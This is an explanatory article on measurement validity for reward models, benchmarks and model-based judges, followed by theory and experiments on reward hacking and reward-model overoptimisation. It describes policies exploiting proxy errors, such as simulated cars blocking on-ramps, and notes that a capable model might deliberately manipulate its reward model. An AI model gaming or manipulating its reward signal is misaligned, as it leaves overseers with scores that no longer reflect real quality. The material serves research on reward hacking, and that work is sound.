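# Measurement validity in AI training, evaluation and deployment: reward models, benchmarks and model-based judges

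## Reward models, benchmarks, judges and the meaning of validity

Measurement validity concerns whether a score means what people take it to mean. Psychologists and educators have debated it for roughly a century, mostly over school examinations, personality questionnaires and intelligence tests. AI developers now face the same problem because they rely largely on scores to guide and judge their systems. A score can determine which behaviour training strengthens, which of two models looks better and, in some products, whether an answer reaches the user.

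Most of these scores come from reward models, benchmarks and model-based judges. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences so that it can score any response. They then train the main system to produce responses that score higher, and some products also use a reward model after release to choose among several draft answers. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that together represent some ability or property. Developers run benchmarks during training to compare versions of a model, and before release to describe the finished one. Regulators have also begun to use benchmarks. As *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out, the European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A model-based judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs.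 It is the usual choice when no simple rule can grade an answer, as with summaries or advice.

These roles overlap. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for documenting judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of judges into producing data, training models and evaluating them. They also ask users to state whether the judge runs in a live product. One judge can do several of these jobs. Suppose a company prompts a language model to read a chatbot's reply and return the probability that the reply is harmless. During training, the company can use that probability as the reward. Before release, it can run the same judge over ten thousand test conversations and publish the share that pass. After release, it can block every reply that scores below a cut-off.

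A company may use the same judge model and prompt in training, testing and live use, but it draws a different conclusion from the score each time. In training, it assumes that raising the score will make the chatbot less harmful. In testing, it concludes that this version is safer than the last one, and in live use, that a particular reply can be sent. Evidence for one of these conclusions may not support the others. A chatbot trained against a judge will also tend to score well when the same judge tests it, whether or not it has become less harmful.

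### How a reward model turns preferences into numbers

To build a reward model, developers show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952. The model gives each response a strength, r, and turns the gap between two strengths into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

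P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that the rater chooses A is about 0.73. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. In a reward model, r is the output of a neural network that takes the prompt and the response as input. Developers adjust the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a less probable choice changes the network more.

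The formula limits what a reward score can mean. Adding 10 to both responses' scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and a score of 3.2 does not by itself mean "good". Because raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the data give no direct support for comparing scores across prompts. The model also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If 73 percent of raters prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, then 88 percent must prefer A to C. Real raters may not fit this pattern, for instance because they weigh accuracy in one comparison and tone in another. In that case, no single number per response can reproduce their choices, and the fitted scores only approximate them.

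The Bradley-Terry model describes what raters choose, which may not be what is better. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training raises, from the true reward, the quality that the score is meant to measure.

### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The system draws n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The underlying language model does not change. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake.

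Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. After many rounds the policy may write text quite unlike anything the raters saw, and there the reward model is extrapolating. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift, so that training maximises

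average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its old one. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 reward points.

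The value of β affects how strongly the policy favours responses with higher rewards. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, equally probable at the start, with rewards of 2 and 1. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It picks the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

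The same measure applies to best-of-n sampling, whose divergence from the starting model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 for n = 16. Researchers can therefore compare the two methods at equal divergence. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, some of which lie close to the starting point.

### What a benchmark consists of

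In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve a short word problem in a few steps of basic arithmetic. The metric is the share of test problems for which the model's final number matches the reference answer.

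The phenomenon, the task and the metric may not match. The metric gives full marks to a correct number that the model reached by bad reasoning, and a strict scoring program may give none to a correct number in an unexpected format. The task leaves out geometry, proof and most of what a mathematician would call mathematics. People also don't all mean the same thing by "reasoning", the phenomenon being measured.

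In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described this process of turning an idea into a number, and Chehbouni and colleagues base their guidelines for judges on that account. It has four levels. The first, the background concept, covers everything people might mean by a word such as "harm". The second, the systematised concept, is the one meaning the researcher chooses and defines. The third, the indicator, is the procedure that scores cases, which here is the judge with its prompt. The fourth is the scores. In this framework, a measurement is valid when the scores can support conclusions about the systematised concept.

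Chehbouni and colleagues criticise safety evaluations for often reducing harm, a complicated social notion, to a yes-or-no judgement about a piece of text. A judge may therefore measure something narrower than harm even if it makes no errors. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described the same problem with aggressiveness in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. If one researcher uses the word for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. More data will not settle their disagreement, because they define the word differently.

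### Validity, reliability and calibration

Validity, by the standard definition, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. This definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

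A judge can be perfectly reliable and usually correct, yet have no validity as a way of telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are good and 30 are bad, and the judge passes all of them. A second run gives the same verdicts, so its reliability is perfect. It agrees with the truth 70 percent of the time, which might look respectable in a report. Its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, is 100 percent, but its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails, is zero.

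Suppose the same judge attaches a probability of 0.70 to every pass. It is well calibrated on these 100 answers, because 70 percent of them are good, but its probabilities still don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the system later faces harder questions and only 40 percent of its answers are good, the judge will also be poorly calibrated, even though it hasn't changed.

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by putting groups of answers in the right order but giving them the wrong probabilities. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to each answer in a group where 60 percent are good, and 0.5 to each answer in a group where 20 percent are good. That may be enough for choosing the better of two drafts, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that releases every answer above 0.9.

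### Claims about criteria and claims about constructs

How much evidence a score needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The conclusion may be about a criterion, which is an outcome people can observe directly, such as whether a programmer accepts a piece of code into a project. It may instead be about a construct, which is an abstract property nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or harmlessness. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer gives workers a block test only because it may predict something that matters on the job. The employer needs evidence that it does, but no theory of block-handling. A psychologist who says a test measures anxiety needs a good deal more evidence, because anxiety is a construct.

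Salaudeen and colleagues apply this distinction to AI and use five forms of validity. The table shows the question behind each form and how it applies to the claim that high accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is a sign of reasoning.

| Form | General question | Olympiad accuracy as a sign of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the relevant cases? | Do olympiad problems sample enough of what reasoning includes? |
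| Criterion | Does the score match or predict an accepted outcome? | Does the accuracy predict results on, say, common-sense reasoning tests? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the intended property and little else? | Do the problems call on every part of reasoning, and only on reasoning? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the success carry over to textbook problems in other formats? |
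| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Does the focus on olympiads draw research away from other reasoning skills? |

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is a system that solves olympiad problems accurately. They find it reasonable to claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. They consider the claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert much weaker, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and olympiad results provide little evidence about these.

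The argument from overlapping techniques is weaker than they suggest, since olympiad problems are supposed to be solvable with school mathematics, and linear algebra is mostly a university subject. But the textbook claim has a more important advantage: it is about a criterion, which can be measured directly by giving the system the textbook questions and counting the correct answers. If the two accuracies rise and fall together across many systems, olympiad accuracy is a usable predictor, even if nobody can say what underlying ability it reflects. Expert-level reasoning can't be counted this way. Someone who claims that the score measures it has to say what reasoning consists of, then show that the score correlates with other measures of reasoning and doesn't merely reflect something else, such as memory for published solutions.

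A benchmark that is weak evidence for a broad claim can still be good evidence for a narrow one. Salaudeen and colleagues think discussions of AI evaluation often miss this, and that people discard a measurement once they find that it doesn't capture the broad property in its title.

### A property of the test or of its interpretation?

Validity theorists disagree about what the word "valid" applies to. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service set out the dominant view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which holds that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test. He argues that scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions, so an inference that holds for one group may fail for another. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, in a line that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle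 for making inferences." The *Standards* adopt the same view. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, defends their wording, arguing that interpretation and use form one idea, not two successive steps, because designers build a test with a context of use in mind.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this view in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their account, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on how anyone uses the results.

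Denny Borsboom argues for the same position in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, using a mock "number test" whose only item asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and the evidence supports this, since the numbers do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is valid but the test is worthless, so the validity of an interpretation cannot be the same as the validity of a test. To the objection that Messick had only sensible interpretations in mind, of the form "this test measures that attribute", Borsboom replies that calling such an interpretation valid adds nothing to calling it true. He thinks his opponents have confused validity, which a test has or lacks, with validation, the process of finding out whether a test has it.

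He also doubts that scientific soundness, predictive power and good social consequences can be combined into a single measure, as Messick's unified view seems to imply. Suppose a medical school selects students from several ethnic groups by IQ score. If the test is unbiased and the spread of scores differs between groups, the best prediction of later performance may require a cut-off of 115 for one group and 120 for another, which most people would call unfair. A single cut-off would look fairer but select worse doctors. Choosing between these policies is a moral decision that a broader concept of validity doesn't settle.

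Borsboom's position requires the attribute to exist, which is easy to accept for the correctness of an arithmetic answer and harder to accept for "general capability". He treats socio-economic status as an index that researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood, not as an attribute they measure. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard score that averages unrelated tasks is an index, and the choice of tasks is a matter of convention and usefulness.

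For AI scores, the wording of the *Standards* is more practical than Borsboom's, because the same judge often does several jobs and may be fit for only some of them. Borsboom's causal question is still worth asking about any judge or reward model. Would the score rise if an answer became more correct and nothing else about it changed, and would it also rise if the answer only became longer?

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

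Cronbach and Meehl illustrate validation with an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Average scores are highest among patients diagnosed with anxiety. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation, which makes academic ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result would settle the matter, but together they are persuasive because a rival explanation would have to account for all of them, including the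 near-zero correlations.

Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations around a construct a nomological network. Borsboom objects that psychology has no networks precise enough to fix what a term refers to. He points out that many things correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with crime, and most of them are not intelligence. The objection also applies to AI, where Salaudeen and colleagues concede that no explicit network for AI constructs exists. But it is an objection to defining validity by the network. Borsboom still accepts that a bad mismatch between predicted and observed relations is a sign that something is wrong somewhere.

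When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory behind the prediction, or the design of the study, according to Cronbach and Meehl, and the failure alone does not show which. The outside standard may also be wrong. They imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and finding that the psychiatrist called an easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If the test disagrees with that rating, there is no reason to assume that the test is wrong. The same problem arises when people check a model-based judge against human labels from raters who were hurried or disagreed with each other.

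Different faults also need different detection methods. Messick names two general threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the property it is meant to measure, as GSM8K leaves out proof. Experts can often find this by reading the tasks. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the property raises or lowers scores. For example, Messick describes a reading test on which some pupils score too high because they already know the passage. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data, can inflate a model's scores in the same way. Reading the tasks will not reveal contamination, so researchers have to search the training data or test the model on new problems.

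In practice, judges are often validated with less evidence than this. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, users typically tune a judge, run it, and report its correlation with one reference measure of their choice. That correlation is evidence for only one aspect of validity. Messick does not require every form of evidence in every case. He allows that small samples or a poor criterion may rule some out, but then the validation has to rely more on the others. The company with the harmlessness judge could check its test conversations for missing kinds of harm, edit replies to see what changes the score, compare the verdicts with those of careful human reviewers, and track what happens to users after release. Even if the judge correlated highly with reviewers on test conversations, the company would still need to check live ones.

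## What theory proves about imperfect rewards

Researchers can answer some questions about reward models without training one. For example, they can prove when raising an imperfect proxy reward could lower the true reward. Such a proof applies to any system that meets its assumptions, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusion.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies. J₁(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns under one of them, and J₂(π) is its average under the other. They call the pair hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

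J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a training run that raises it can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

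Unlike the robot, which either cleans a room or leaves it, a language model chooses its words with some probability, so its policy is stochastic. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant (giving every policy the same value), they must put all policies in the same order. So a useful proxy is completely safe to optimise only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards, which taken literally would make even a perfect copy of the true reward hackable.

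The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language model fits this description if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and responses have a maximum length.

An example with three responses shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, which is the right order. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5. A policy that gives A 60 percent of the time and C otherwise averages 1.2 on both. The second policy is better, but the proxy ranks it lower. To rule out every such reversal, the reward model has to get the spacing between the rewards right as well as their order.

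The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted, as long as the restricted set contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the probabilities of some policy in the set can shift slightly in any direction without leaving it. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within a small margin of the best achievable reward meets this condition, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. By the same reasoning, so does the set of policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model, provided that model gives every token some probability. A KL penalty may keep training away from the worst policies, but it doesn't make the rewards unhackable.

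Finite sets of policies, by contrast, can allow an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, if a policy must always give A, always give B or always give C, a reward model that scores the responses 1, 1 and 0 is unhackable, even though it doesn't distinguish A from B. Skalse and colleagues claim that every finite set allows such a proxy, as long as at least two of its policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, must not all lie on one straight line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and if the true reward distinguishes the two, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or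 trivial, respectively.

Unhackability can be useful even when it is proved for only two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves it for a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under a repaired reward. The repaired and true rewards therefore cannot rank these two policies in opposite orders, but the result does not cover any other policies.

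A hackable pair may never cause trouble, because the definition requires only that two wrongly ordered policies exist, and training may never move from one to the other. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, remarking that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, which does not establish how large the loss is. In the case with three responses, the loss from following the proxy is 0.2 points.

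### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional form, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. In the extremal form, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, for example through a common cause, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In the adversarial form, an agent, possibly the policy itself, manipulates the proxy.

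Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example of the causal form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Let V be a response's true quality and X the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is U = V + X. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then U has variance 2, and its covariance with V is 1. For normal variables, the expected true quality at a given score is

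E[V | U = u] = u × Cov(V, U) / Var(U) = u / 2

Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the proxy score. A response with a proxy score of 3 therefore has an expected true quality of 1.5.

Under the same assumptions, the proxy orders two random responses correctly 75 percent of the time. If D is the difference in their true quality and E is the difference in their errors, the proxy is right when D and D + E have the same sign. The point (D, E) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. When D is positive, that direction is between −90 and 90 degrees from the positive D axis, and D + E is also positive if the angle is above −45 degrees. This covers 135 of the 180 degrees, or 75 percent, and the fraction is the same when D is negative, by symmetry.

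Error of this kind reduces the gain from selection but doesn't reverse it. With best-of-16 sampling, the winning response has an average proxy score of about 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 if responses were chosen directly by true quality. Sampling more responses continues to improve the true quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule can correct for it, and the extremal form as harder to anticipate. Here, the Bayesian correction is to halve every score, which makes the estimates of quality accurate on average but doesn't change which response wins.

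### What heavy-tailed error changes

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so very large values occasionally occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

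For example, suppose the probability that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors in 1 percent of its responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by at least 10 points, but with a divergence of about 0.0003. Under the normal-noise assumptions, raising the average proxy reward by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 25.

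Such a small divergence leaves true quality almost unchanged if quality is not heavy-tailed. The policy's proxy reward can then grow without limit while its answers get no better, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They separate cases where over-optimisation is useless from cases where it does harm. Catastrophic Goodhart is a case of the first kind, because quality ends up where it began.

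The proof shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, in which case true quality might grow too. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy on its own responses, and the policy may never produce one that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

Light-tailed error can give the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality at the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero. With normal noise, the average true quality at that optimum is 1/β, so weakening the penalty always raises it.

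It matters a great deal whether a reward model's errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model whose errors average zero at every level of true quality but vary in size. True quality is normal with variance 1. Errors are normal with variance 4 for responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that true quality approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It should approach 1, because a response near the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. In either case, stronger selection eventually stops improving true quality.

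Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice by examining two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. If the errors are light-tailed, though, heavy tails can't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a fall in true reward under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that the features which inflate a score also tend to make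 the answer worse.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually stop reinforcement learning after a few passes over the prompts, so how quickly the true reward rises matters as well as the level it would eventually reach. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, does not determine this speed.

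The reason is that training pushes a policy towards responses that score above its average. In the simplest case, the push towards a response equals its probability multiplied by the gap between its score and that average. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad response equally often. With a reward model that scores them 1 and 0, the push towards the good response is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With one that scores them 0.505 and 0.495, it is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but training with the second starts a hundred times more slowly. Putting all reward models on a common scale does not remove the problem, because a model may still give very different scores to responses the policy rarely gives and nearly equal scores to those it usually gives.

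Razin and colleagues measure this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes a minimum time proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. It assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

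Under the further simplification that every complete response has its own adjustable probability, they prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The inaccurate one only has to score a very good response much higher than the rest, even if it ranks the others wrongly. They also prove that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. If the policy already gives a particular good response fairly often, it learns quickly from a reward model that singles out that response. If the policy almost never gives that response, a reward model that singles out a different good one may work better. These results don't apply to best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

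In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models, which correctly ranked between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate version of ArmoRM by keeping its rankings but squeezing its scores closer together. This version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one proxy did better than ArmoRM itself, which had a lower reward variance than any of the five. The advantage did not last, because the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may eventually fall.

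After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on responses from an outside dataset had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy does harm, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues deliberately built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

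Razin and colleagues then used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Most benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy alone, so they omit information that a developer needs to choose one for a particular policy.

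### What low error and high correlation guarantee

Accuracy on a test set is also a weak guide to the worst outcome of training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study regret, the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret, mainly because training changes which responses the policy gives.

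A small example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a worthless response has a true reward of 0. The worthless response makes up one in 10,000 responses in the test data. If the reward model wrongly scores it 2 and makes no other mistakes, the model's average error is 0.0002. A policy that maximises the score will always give the worthless response, so its regret is 1. An average error below 0.0001 would rule this out, because the worthless response would then score lower than the best one.

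For a language model, the guarantee requires far more than anyone can measure. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most one in 10⁴⁵⁰. Fluri and colleagues report in their post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that for many reward-learning methods, large classes of realistic data distributions offer no worst-case safety.

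In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set a weaker requirement. A score counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over what a base policy does. For a language model, the base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars drive normally. Autonomous cars trained on average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

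They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The formula measures both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old probability, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't take the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows very large when the new policy makes something extremely rare much more common. The policy that produced one-in-a-billion errors 1 percent of the time had a KL divergence of 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

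The bound is valid but very loose. In the normal-noise case, r is about 0.71. When the KL-penalised optimum raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.10, but the actual gain is 0.71. At two standard deviations, the actual gain is 1.41, but the bound is −4.5, too low to be useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty on the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses gradually moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range but barely changed a penalty on actions alone. The best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600, while their recommended penalty gave −47,600. Penalizing situations as well as actions makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single response,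 and the results there were much closer. With a larger reward model used as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer would not know without observing the true reward.

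None of these theorems quantifies the loss in a real system. The normal-noise calculation gives exact figures only because it assumes how the errors behave, and using Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires estimating a correlation from true rewards. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than their worst case and leave open how much of the trouble seen in practice their analysis explains. Settling that requires measuring the true reward of the trained policy's responses.

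## Training experiments with a known true reward

Measuring the true reward throughout a training run would normally take a huge number of careful human judgements. Researchers instead use a stand-in for the true reward that they can compute at any time. This may be a direct check, such as an answer key, or a gold scorer, which is a large reward model whose scores count as the truth in the experiment. They optimise a policy against a weaker proxy reward and score its responses with both measures during training. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the stand-in's score falls, the policy is gaining only from the proxy's errors.

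### The shape of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the design that later experiments of this kind follow. They used an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They compared 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

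The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

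With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. The peak is α²/(4β) = 1, or one standard deviation above the starting policy, and reaching it takes about 147 draws. Sixteen draws already give a gold reward of 0.90, so the next 131 add only 0.10, and with 60,000 draws the reward falls back to 0.66. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, at a height of β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is a gold reward of 1.36 at a KL divergence of about 7.4.

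Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula also fit the new results, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the data they had when they chose it. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the results substantially.

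Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once a model is capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

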